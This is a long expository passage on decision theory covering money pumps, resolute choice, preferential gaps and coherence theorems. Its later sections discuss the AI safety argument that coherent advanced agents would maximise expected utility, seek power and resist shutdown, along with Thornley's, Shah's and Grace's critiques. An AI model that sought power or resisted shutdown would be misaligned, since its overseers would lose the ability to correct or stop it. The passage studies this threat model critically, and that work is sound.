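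Gustafsson answers that if Mr S can change his preferences by adopting a plan, this is a further option that the original case left out. We should include it when we describe his choice. We can also suppose that changing his preferences would take an effort he would pay $50 to avoid. He then does better to give the department head $25, and the money pump works as before. Mr S can reply that changing his preferences is in fact easy. If so, we can criticise him only by appealing to possible situations in which it would be hard.

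### Caring about the plan

Perhaps Mr S cares about doing what he planned. The last offer then gives him a choice between the full post with his plan kept and the assistant post with his plan broken, and he may prefer to keep the plan.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example that makes this kind of preference look sensible. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. The mother now prefers giving her the treat to tossing again, although she preferred a toss before. It seems reasonable for her to take account of the chance that Benjamin had, even though he can no longer win.

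Gustafsson agrees that the mother is reasonable, but thinks this is because she cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it through favouritism. Mr S has no comparable reason to stick to his plan. Any reasons he had for making it are gone by the last offer, and the fact that he made it is not itself a reason to follow it.

Wanting not to be a victim doesn't help Mr S either. By the time of the later offers, he can't get back anything he has already given up, so caring about it would be like finishing a bad meal because he had paid for it. Gustafsson extends this argument to the offer of the full post for $25. Since Mr S can foresee that he won't keep the post for free, he should treat the chance of doing so as already lost.

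But some people do care about finishing what they set out to do, and if reason doesn't judge ultimate ends, it is hard to see how it can condemn this one. Gustafsson admits that he places a substantive restriction on what people can rationally prefer, and that a purely formal decision theory has no such restriction. This is a serious problem for an argument that is supposed to apply to people whatever they want.

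The defence also creates a problem for anyone who uses Mr S as an example of someone who safely violates the axioms. If he cares this much about his plans, the preferences he acts on need not be circular once we describe the outcomes fully, so he may satisfy the axioms after all.

### Ulysses and the mast

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He didn't need to be resolute, because he couldn't have steered towards the Sirens however much he wanted to. *Precommitment* of this kind removes options or makes them less attractive, whereas a resolute person leaves them open and declines to take them.

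Some defenders of resolute choice blur this difference by saying that people who adopt a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since we can usually still do what we have decided not to do. He adds that if adopting a plan did remove later options, adopting it would be an additional option for Mr S at the start, just as Ulysses could sail past the Sirens either tied or untied. The original case does not include this option.

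Precommitment raises no problem for people who look ahead and act on their preferences at each time. If his watch is worth more than $200 to him, the stranded driver could hand it over as security, and his rescuer would know that he would pay the $200 to get it back. You could get the million in the toxin puzzle by signing a contract to give your most prized possessions to your worst enemy unless you drink. As Alfred Mele notes in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Kavka's billionaire forbids such contracts, as well as hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the relevant facts. Without these prohibitions, there would be no puzzle about how to get the million.

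The department head's first offer lets Mr S bind himself, as Ulysses does with the rope. For $25, Mr S gets rid of two later offers that he expects to respond to in a way he doesn't want. People do something similar when they pay for software that blocks distracting websites, and we don't usually call them irrational. But Ulysses has himself tied up because the song will temporarily change what he wants, and people who pay to block websites often expect temptation to do the same to them. Mr S's preferences won't change, so the only preferences he needs protection from are the ones he has when he pays.

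## Options that cannot be compared

Mr S has a preference between any two posts, so he can keep his money only by acting against one of his preferences. Other people have no preference between their options. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who came to him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student could leave for England and join the Free French, or stay with his mother, who had lost one son in the war and lived only for him. He could not say that either course was better. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

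The student has a *preferential gap* between the two courses, which means that he prefers neither and isn't indifferent. If he were indifferent, the offer of a slightly warmer coat than he had expected from the Free French would settle the matter, and it obviously wouldn't. Nor would a slightly better dinner at home. Preferential gaps violate the completeness axiom.

An indifferent person weakly prefers each option to the other, while a person with a gap weakly prefers neither. Gustafsson points out that these definitions alone make no practical difference. If we replaced every indifference in an expected utility maximiser's preferences with a gap, that person would be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore adds that a gap must remain when one of the options is made worse by at least some small amount, as the student's does.

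The test with the coat is not conclusive by itself. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but can't tell either cup from a cup with two. Going from one lump to three is an improvement, yet it doesn't break the tie with two lumps. This person has a limited sense of taste and preferences that violate transitivity, but no gap. So we can infer a gap from the test only if we assume that the person's preferences are otherwise in order. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They also argue that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally. If the student can stay, go, or go with the coat, he can rule out going without it, and he prefers no option to either of the other two.

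Someone who can't compare two options must still do something, and we can't infer from what he does that he prefers it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* raises this problem for the way companies train AI systems on human preferences.

People who rate a system's answers usually have to say which of two is better, and aren't allowed to say that they can't compare them. According to this 2025 paper, a fully rational person can then look irrational. Suppose the student has to choose between two options at a time. He might pick staying over going with the coat, and on another day pick going without the coat over staying. Since he prefers going with the coat to going without it, his preferences would seem circular, although he only picked arbitrarily both times.

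### More than one utility function

We can represent gaps by using several utility functions at once. The hiker should take the valley if the lake has a utility of 0.7 for her, and the ridge if it has a utility of 0.6. Suppose she can't put an exact number on it. She prefers the lake to a gamble between the summit and the hut if the chance of the summit is below 0.6, and prefers the gamble if the chance is above 0.7. In between, she has no preference. Her preferences then fit the set of all utility functions that give the lake between 0.6 and 0.7, with the summit at 1 and the hut at 0. If U is the set, she weakly prefers X to Y exactly when

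EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every utility function in U

She has a gap between the two routes because the ridge is better on one function (0.62 to 0.58) and the valley is better on another (0.66 to 0.64). The gap remains if the valley's chance of the summit rises by one percentage point and its chance of the hut falls by one. If each changes by five points instead, the valley is better on every function in the set (0.63 to 0.62 at one end and 0.71 to 0.64 at the other), so she prefers it.

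In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that some set of utility functions represents a person's preferences in this way if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. Someone with gaps in their preferences can therefore keep most of expected utility theory. Real people may depart further from the theory. Dembo and colleagues found both incompleteness and violations of transitivity in their subjects' choices, and note that nobody has yet tested a model that allows for both against data.

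The hiker might instead have a single utility function, with no fact about which one it is. Gustafsson discusses this possibility in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), using the example of someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law. We can describe her preferences as incomplete, or as complete but indeterminate, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational people can have incomplete preferences, but works if their preferences must be complete, even if they can be indeterminate.

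### The Single-Souring Money Pump

Suppose the clarinettist has a place at a conservatoire. She has a gap between this place and a place at a law school, and a charge of $100 or $200 on either one wouldn't close it. She knows that she will get these offers:

1. She can exchange the conservatoire place for the law place.
2. If she does, she can exchange the law place for the conservatoire place, at a charge of $100.

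If she accepts both, she has paid $100 for a place she could have kept for free. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, since each gives her something she regards as no worse than what she has. This is the *Single-Souring Money Pump*, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997.

The clarinettist's preferences allow the loss but don't require it. She can keep the conservatoire place, or take the law place and stay with it, without going against them. Someone who makes these offers to get her money may end up only swapping one place for another. By contrast, Mr S's preferences require him to pay at the first offer of the Upfront Money Pump.

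A set of utility functions explains the loss. The first exchange is an improvement under a function that favours law, and the second is an improvement under one that favours music. But under every function, making both exchanges is worse than making neither. She loses $100 only if she uses one function to judge the first offer and another to judge the second.

### Gustafsson's case against gaps

Gustafsson tries to turn this possible loss into one that her preferences require. He first argues that she should refuse the first exchange, from these premises:

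- It is irrational to make both exchanges knowingly.
- If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on what the person can still get.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person will in fact choose later.

Suppose her preferences are rational and she makes both exchanges. At the second offer, she can no longer keep the conservatoire place for free, and she has a gap between the remaining options. The second exchange is therefore not irrational, so the first must have been. By the last premise, the first exchange would have been just as irrational if she had then stayed with the law place.

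He also gives a shorter argument against making the first exchange. If she makes it, she may end up with something worse than the conservatoire place, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to it. He calls this reasoning *precautionary* backward induction.

Someone who follows it avoids the Single-Souring Money Pump, but Gustafsson has another for them, the *Precaution Money Pump*. The clarinettist again starts with the conservatoire place, and accepting any offer ends the dealing:

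| Offer | What refusing may lead to | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the conservatoire place for $100 | conservatoire less $200, or law | accepts |
| 2. Keep the conservatoire place for $200 | law | may accept or refuse |
| 3. Take the law place for free | law less $100, or conservatoire | accepts |
| 4. Take the law place for $100 | conservatoire | may accept or refuse |

We start with the last offer, where she has a gap and might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the law place less $100, which is worse than the free law place, and could not leave her with anything she prefers to the free law place. So she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she has a gap between paying $200 for the conservatoire and getting the law place, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her $200, and could not lead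 to anything she prefers to paying $100. So she pays $100 for a place she could have kept by refusing every offer.

Like the Upfront Money Pump, this one doesn't depend on what she would do after a mistake. It does require gaps to be symmetrical, meaning that if a gap remains after a small charge is added to one option, it also remains after some small charge is added to the other. That seems right for the clarinettist, since the difficulty is in comparing the two careers.

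The precautionary reasoning is harder to accept. At the third offer, she is supposed to take the law place for free in case she later pays $100 for it, but she can simply not pay. Gustafsson's argument implies that refusing the third offer is irrational even if she is certain that she would keep the conservatoire place at the last one. He replies that none of his premises becomes less plausible when she is certain what she will do. He thinks the only way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that it would be irrational for her to depart from her usual way of settling such choices, and this contradicts the premise about what she can still get.

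He also answers the objection that completeness is too demanding for limited minds, since nobody has an opinion about every pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them, just as a calculator can work out any sum without having stored the answer. This helps with pairs a person has never considered, but not with Sartre's student, who has compared his options at length and still can't rank them. Gustafsson gives a further argument for completeness in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* (2025).

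### Are there coherence theorems?

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) is about an argument from the AI safety literature. According to the argument, theorems show that agents are liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximising expected utility. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies, the argument goes, so they will maximise expected utility. Its proponents often add that such agents would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

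Thornley denies that there are any such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's, and a similar one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey are not about dominated strategies. Wald's theorem assumes complete preferences. Dutch book arguments restrict degrees of belief but don't rule out preferences such as the clarinettist's. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that agents without circular preferences must rank all their options. Sartre's student is a counterexample, because he has no circular preferences but also no complete ranking.

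Thornley is right about what the theorems state. Someone could still reach the same conclusion by combining von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with a money pump for each of its axioms. He replies that money pumps depend on premises that may be false, and that the premises of the pump for completeness matter most. Gustafsson's full defence of transitivity, independence and continuity relies on completeness, so if the pump for completeness fails, that defence is incomplete too. Gustafsson's pumps against circular preferences and against the person with the switch would survive, because they don't assume completeness. Gaps elsewhere in his preferences therefore wouldn't protect Mr S.

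### Remembering what one turned down

To block the money pumps used to argue for completeness, Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than one already turned down. If the clarinettist exchanges the conservatoire place for the law place, she then refuses to pay $100 to get the conservatoire place back, because she has already turned down the chance to keep it for free.

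The rule also protects her in the Precaution Money Pump. At the fourth offer she would refuse to pay for the law place, because she would have just turned it down when it was free. At the second she would refuse to pay $200, because she would have already turned down the chance to pay $100. She can therefore foresee that if she refuses the first offer, she will get one of the two places at no charge. One is better than the conservatoire place less $100 and the other is no worse, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson's precautionary reasoning also leads her to refuse the first offer, once she knows she will follow the rule later.

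Thornley argues that his rule never requires people to act against a preference, as Mr S would have to, provided they know what offers are coming, look ahead, and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose the rule did require someone to take C although they prefer B to C, because they earlier turned down A and prefer A to B. By transitivity, they also prefer A to C, so everything they can still get is worse than A. But they could have foreseen this when A was on offer, and they would have taken A.

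The rule conflicts with Gustafsson's premise that only the remaining options matter. He regards the conservatoire place that the clarinettist gave up as a sunk cost, which should not affect her decision about the second offer. He allows people to remember what they turned down but denies that this gives them a reason to choose differently, so the objection in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* that he assumes people have no memory is not strictly accurate.

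The clarinettist may not need a reason of that kind. Her preferences leave the second choice open, so Gustafsson agrees that it isn't irrational for her to stay with the law place. She could decide by tossing a coin, and deciding by remembering what she turned down is no less rational and saves her from losing $100. Gustafsson can reply that someone with the same preferences could rationally decide the other way and lose the money, but this possibility gives the clarinettist no reason to change her preferences if she reliably follows the rule.

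The rule needs revising when chance is involved. Suppose someone turns down $40 in favor of a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The coin lands tails, and a friend then offers them either $1 or $2. Both are worse than the $40, so the rule forbids taking either. The person should instead compare whole plans, using the chances as they stood at the start.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule for people with gaps and proves that those who follow it don't choose dominated strategies. We can see how a rule of this kind works when there are finitely many plans and no chance events:

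1. List the outcomes of all the plans available at the start, and cross out every outcome that is worse than another on the list. If strict preferences don't run in a circle, at least one outcome remains.
2. At each choice, take only an option from which some remaining outcome is still within reach.
3. The final outcome is then one of those that remain, so no plan available at the start would have led to anything better.

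A person who follows the rule never has to turn down an outcome for one they prefer less, because both were on the list at the start and they would have ruled out the less preferred one then. With chance events, the person can list the prospects of whole plans instead. If their preferences satisfy independence, they will still never have to act against a preference, since a better choice at any point they might reach would have made the whole plan better.

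### Does the rule fill the gaps?

Once the clarinettist has taken the law place, she refuses to pay $100 to go back to the conservatoire, just as she would if she preferred law. Critics of Thornley's rule say that it gradually completes a person's preferences, because each option the person turns down restricts what they may choose later. If so, people with incomplete preferences escape the money pump only by acting as if their preferences were complete.

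But in the Single-Souring Money Pump, the rule only stops the clarinettist from paying $100 for the conservatoire place, which everyone who would rather keep the $100 should avoid. She can still get either place for free. The gap also passes Thornley's test, because before she chooses, adding a dollar to one of the places wouldn't settle which to take, whereas it would if she were indifferent. Watching her choose once wouldn't reveal the gap, though, because someone who preferred the place she ends up with would have made the same choices.

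John Wentworth and David Lorell give a stronger version of the objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). We can think of a person with gaps in their preferences as a committee that makes a change only if no member objects, where each member has their own utility function. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members can gain by making commitments in advance, and that these commitments fill the gaps.

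Suppose the clarinettist later has a job that combines some music with some legal work. A coin toss will decide whether she gets an offer from an orchestra or from a law firm. The orchestra job is better than her present one by 6 on the function that favours music and worse by 2 on the function that favours law. For the law firm, these figures are reversed. Before the toss, her plans have these expected gains:

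| Plan | Function that favours music | Function that favours law |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | 2 | 2 |
| Accept only the orchestra | 3 | −1 |
| Accept only the law firm | −1 | 3 |

If the committee waits until after the toss to decide, one member will object to whichever offer arrives, so she will keep her present job. Both members would do better by agreeing beforehand to accept either offer. After the toss she has a gap between accepting and refusing, so keeping the agreement doesn't go against her preferences.

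She would also accept either offer if she maximised the average of the two functions. We can prove, in the same way as for Alice's fruit, that if no plan or random mixture of plans is better than hers on one function without being worse on another, then her plan maximises some weighted average of the functions. So if she plans well for a whole series of choices, we can describe her as maximising a single utility function throughout that series.

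This doesn't show that she must fill every gap. Refusing both offers is the only dominated plan, and she has a gap between any two of the other three. Accepting only the orchestra is best if the function that favours music has a weight of more than three quarters, and accepting either offer is best if that weight is between a quarter and three quarters. Her preferences don't determine which weight to use, and a slightly higher salary at the law firm need not settle it. The argument also requires her to foresee the offers, know how likely they are and be able to keep to an agreement, and she may have no plan for an unexpected offer.

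People who can't settle on exact probabilities face similar pressure to coordinate their choices. *Choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) examines E-Admissibility, a theory that represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions and permits any option that has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. Suppose one function in the walker's set gives rain a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.7. A ticket pays $1 if it rains. The walker may buy it for 60 cents, because that is best on the second function, or sell it for 40 cents, because that is best on the first.

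Suppose the walker is equally likely to get either offer and plans to accept whichever comes. On the first function, buying loses 30 cents on average and selling gains 10. On the second, buying gains 10 cents and selling loses 30. The plan therefore has an expected loss of 10 cents on both functions, and the walker would do better to refuse both offers. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that E-Admissibility permits a plan for such uncertain choices only if a single probability function makes the plan's choices best in almost every case. Tossing a coin each time between the permitted options doesn't solve the problem either.

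They leave open how much someone who follows this advice differs from an expected utility maximiser who was free to choose which probabilities to adopt. The two may make all the same choices, but the person following the advice can still regard another probability function in the set as equally reasonable and admit that a different plan would have been no worse.

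## Whether the constraints rule out any behaviour

People with gaps in their preferences can make the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility. According to the *triviality objection*, the same is true of everyone else. Whatever sequence of actions a person performs, they maximise a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to every other. If this construction always works, the requirement to maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour.

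### A round trip by taxi

Arbital repeats Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of money on taxis. Suppose he starts in San Francisco and has three chances to pay $20 for a ride to a city he prefers to the one he is in. He takes all three and ends up back in San Francisco with $60 less.

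When we point this out, he says he wanted the round trip. Of the eight possible sequences of staying and riding, he gives a utility of 1 to riding three times and 0 to the other seven, so by that standard he has chosen perfectly. This excuse is often true. Grace (2021) notes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that people pay to fly to Paris and then pay again to fly home, and no airline has exploited them, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris.

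Asking what the traveller would have done in other situations can't show that he violates the constraints. Whatever his strategy is, we can give him one point each time he does what it prescribes and no points otherwise. Following the strategy for three steps then earns three points, and departing from it earns at most two.

But the objection shows only that his behaviour alone can't prove him irrational. If he really cares about nothing except which city he is in and how much money he has, he has wasted $60, even if we can invent a utility function afterwards that fits what he did. We might find out what he cares about by asking, before he sets off, whether he would pay $60 for a tour that ends where it starts. A tourist might agree, but someone who cares only about cities and money would refuse, because he would end up in San Francisco either way and the tour would leave him $60 poorer.

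The traveller could reply that he likes round trips only when he buys them one ride at a time. To answer him, we need to decide which differences between outcomes can count.

### Telling outcomes apart

In Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. We can remove the circle by splitting "staying at home" into two outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering last. This ranking is reasonable if he thinks it cowardly to avoid a climb. But we could remove any circle by splitting outcomes in this way.

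Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If Maurice can rationally mind being a coward, he faces four outcomes and his preferences are not circular. But if he has no good reason to care what he turned down, he faces only three outcomes and his preferences are circular.

Gustafsson prefers a slightly different principle, on which two outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. The two principles disagree if some options are so unlike that rationality requires a preferential gap between them. Suppose nobody could rationally prefer a career in music to one in law, or the reverse. Broome's principle would then require us to treat the two careers as the same outcome, which is absurd.

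The cups of coffee seem to pose a problem for Gustafsson's principle. If you ought to be indifferent between cups that taste the same to you, then a cup with one lump of sugar is the same outcome as a cup with two, and a cup with two is the same as a cup with three, although you can taste the difference between one lump and three. Gustafsson answers that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because the cup with one tastes different from the cup with three, while the cup with two tastes the same as it.

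Either principle allows the traveller to want a tour. But Gustafsson would not allow him, or Mr S, to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake, and followers of Hume may object to such a restriction. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean says only that no preference is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but thinks some patterns of preferences are. Most of the arguments about money pumps seem to suit the moderate Humean. But Broome argues that the requirements of rationality have no force unless we restrict what people can rationally care about. And if we tell the traveller that he must be indifferent between two outcomes, we are criticising a single preference, which a moderate Humean cannot do.

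*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate Humean. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. We can then ask what Maurice cares about without asking what he should care about. If he doesn't care about cowardice, splitting the outcome misdescribes his choice, and his preferences are circular.

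I think this is the better reply, because it lets us criticise Maurice by his own standards. But the criticism then depends on facts about him that we may be unable to discover, and it won't apply to people with sufficiently unusual concerns.

### The toy coherence theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) respond to the triviality objection by assuming that the agent cares only about the state it ends in. The agent moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps, and the result of each move is certain. A strategy specifies a move from every state at every step, and it is optimal if it always leads to the best final state that the agent can still reach.

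The theorem is that some strategies are optimal only if every final state has the same value. Suppose a strategy picks A over B from one state and B over A from another. If it is optimal, A and B must lead to equally good final states. The same is true of A, B and C if it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If ties like these connect all the final states, the strategy is optimal only for someone who doesn't care which one they reach. Otherwise, we can group the tied states and rank the groups so that the strategy is optimal.

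Suppose the traveller has one move left, and can stay where he is or go to either of the other two cities. A strategy picks a destination for each of the three cities he might be in, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies. One is to always stay put. If this strategy is optimal, San Francisco must be at least as good as Oakland and San Jose, since he could have gone from there to either. The same reasoning applies to Oakland and San Jose, so all three cities must be equally good.

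Always riding on to the next city has the same result, since it also picks each city from some starting point. Six of the 27 strategies pick every city once, and the theorem rules out all six for anyone who cares where he ends up. Each of the other 21 leaves out at least one city, so it is optimal for someone who likes the cities it leaves out less than the ones it picks.

We have to know the whole strategy to draw these conclusions. If we see only a single round trip that ends in San Francisco, we can't rule out that the traveller likes San Francisco best and took a roundabout way of staying there. To criticise the trip itself, we have to include his money in the final state and assume that he wants more of it.

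The theorem also has a version for people who make small mistakes. If a traveller always stays where he is, and by his own preferences this is never more than $5 worse than moving, he can't think any city is more than $5 better than another.

The restriction to final states is essential because if the traveller can also value what happens on the way, every strategy is optimal for some values. We can simply reward each step the strategy prescribes. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. We can produce any field by putting charges in the right places, but only some fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, their theorem excludes strategies only when people act now to affect something later.

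We could include other aims by adding detail to the final state, such as whether the traveller kept a promise on the way. But each added detail weakens the theorem. If the final state includes a complete record of the journey, no two routes lead to the same state, and every strategy is again optimal for somebody who isn't indifferent.

The theorem therefore holds whether someone wants to end up in Oakland to hear an opera or to burn down the opera house. It does not hold for someone who wants to sing a song, because they end up silent whether or not they sing it. Gustafsson can criticise more people than Wentworth and Lorell can, but only by saying that some concerns are irrational.

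The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof would fail if the agent were uncertain about this, so the theorem does not support weighting utilities by probabilities.

### Shah and Grace on artificial agents

The researcher Rohin Shah made the triviality objection prominent in AI safety. Like Thornley, he criticised the argument from coherence theorems to dangerous AI, but he objected to a different step, the one from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reply, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

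For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises the utility function that gives 1 to each twitch it makes and 0 to anything else. It has no use for money or power, and nobody needs to fear it. According to the same comment, Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that he is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggests.

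Grace agrees that a coherent agent need not be goal-directed. But she objects that the practical question is how likely various behaviours are, and that pressure towards coherence could make goal-directed behaviour more likely without making any other behaviour impossible.

She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for an evening-only membership, $1 more than the ordinary one cost. The program might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change,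 even though an observer could make up a utility function that fits everything it did.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

She thinks that agents usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, because they waste less effort. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities will spend much of its time undoing its own work. She also doesn't expect many agents to become coherent in the way the twitching robot is. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start wanting one peculiar series of purchases.

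This pressure can come from outside the agent. Developers may correct a system that wastes things they want, and coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. But Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. She also says her argument doesn't clearly apply to something that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

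Shah and Grace can both be right. Shah's argument shows that the axioms alone don't prove that advanced AI will pursue goals. Grace's argument applies to systems that already have a goal, such as getting money or a gym membership, and developers may give systems such goals by training them to get results. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* similarly asks why we should expect a superintelligent system to maximise utility in the restricted sense that makes such systems seem dangerous. The answer depends on how people build these systems.

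### Why should an incoherent agent change?

Grace assumes that an incoherent agent has a reason to become coherent, but she adds that it isn't clear to her that it should want to by its own lights. The traveller prefers San Francisco to San Francisco with $60 less. He also preferred each ride to staying where he was:

| He had | He preferred |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | Oakland, less $20 |
| Oakland, less $20 | San Jose, less $40 |
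| San Jose, less $40 | San Francisco, less $60 |

We tell him to change because he has lost $60. He could answer that he lost it through three improvements, and ask why one preference should outweigh three. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) mentions that such an agent might conclude that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of good exchanges.

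The traveller's preferences don't imply that he is better off with $60 less. To infer that from the three improvements, he would have to assume transitivity, which his preferences violate. But he already prefers being in San Francisco with the $60 to being there without it, so he can count the round trip as a loss compared with staying at home, even without a consistent ranking of everything.

But he can't use his preferences to decide how to change. Suppose he could become someone who stops in one of the three cities. He would prefer stopping in San Francisco or Oakland to completing the circle, but he would rather complete the circle than stop in San Jose. Of the first two, he prefers Oakland, which costs him $20, but he would then want to go on to San Jose. So whichever option he chooses, there is another he now prefers.

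So the traveller has a reason to avoid going all the way round, but no single standard determines the best way for him to become coherent. This fits Niko Kolodny's doubt that there is any reason to be coherent as such, since the traveller's aim is to keep his $60.

Someone other than the agent may have a clearer standard for judging its behaviour. Grace describes a person who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and owns an AI system that pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday. The system may be coherent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. But the two could have done better together, and the owner has a reason to change the system even if the system has no reason to change itself.

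### When coherence costs too much

According to AI Impacts, the prospect of a loss will make an agent more coherent only if the agent notices the problem, is moved by the loss and can change its preferences. The likely loss also has to be large enough to be worth preventing, and often it isn't.

The tenant described earlier prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of three criteria. If three flats are equally likely to come in any order on each criterion, and the rankings are independent, only 12 of the 216 (6 × 6 × 6) possible combinations of rankings produce circular preferences. Even if a dishonest agent could take $25 from the tenant every time this happened, the average loss would be only about $1.40 for each set of three flats. The tenant could avoid this loss by working out exactly how much rent a better location is worth, but the evening spent doing so might easily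 be worth more to them than the money saved.

The economist Herbert Simon argued that people usually *satisfice*, meaning they look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Suppose that many flats differ only in their fee, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and that each viewing takes time worth $40. Someone who views ten flats and takes the cheapest will pay an average fee of about $91 and spend $400 on viewings, for a total of $491. Someone who takes the first flat with a fee below $300 will pay an average fee of $150 and need about 3.3 viewings, which cost $133, for a total of $283.

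The satisficer's choices between flats look inconsistent to an observer. A satisficer will take a flat with a fee of $250 if they see it before one with a fee of $100, but will take the cheaper one if they see that first. A defender of expected utility theory can reply that this rule does well because it saves on viewings, and that a person who counts the cost of viewings should use a rule like this. The best cut-off is about $283, but using $300 costs less than a dollar more on average, so calculating the exact figure isn't worth the trouble.

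In harder problems, finding the best option may be impossible. Suppose a courier wants the shortest route that visits twenty cities and returns to the start. There are about 61 million billion routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. Better methods can solve a problem of this size quickly, but for every known exact method, the time needed in the worst case grows enormously as we add cities. A courier who always drives to the nearest city not yet visited needs to look at no more than 190 distances. The resulting route is often longer than the shortest one, but the courier can find it without a long wait.

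Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that many decisions are too complex for people to solve exactly, and that people rely on simple rules instead. They recommend explaining human choices by *resource rationality*, which means judging a way of deciding by how well it works given limited time and computing power. They also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and cite Adam Bales among recent critics of the assumption that advanced AI systems will do so. In their view, an AI system could have consistent preferences within a task without having a single utility function covering everything.

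A defender of expected utility theory can accept much of this. We compared the tenant's and the satisficer's rules by their average results, after subtracting the effort of using them, which is itself an expected utility calculation. So the theory could apply to the choice of a rule, even if following that rule sometimes leads to inconsistent choices.

But choosing a rule takes effort too. To find out whether it was worth calculating the best cut-off for the fee, we had to calculate it. Someone who first tried to work out how much effort to spend on the calculation would face the same problem again. At some point they have to use a rule without checking that it is the best one.
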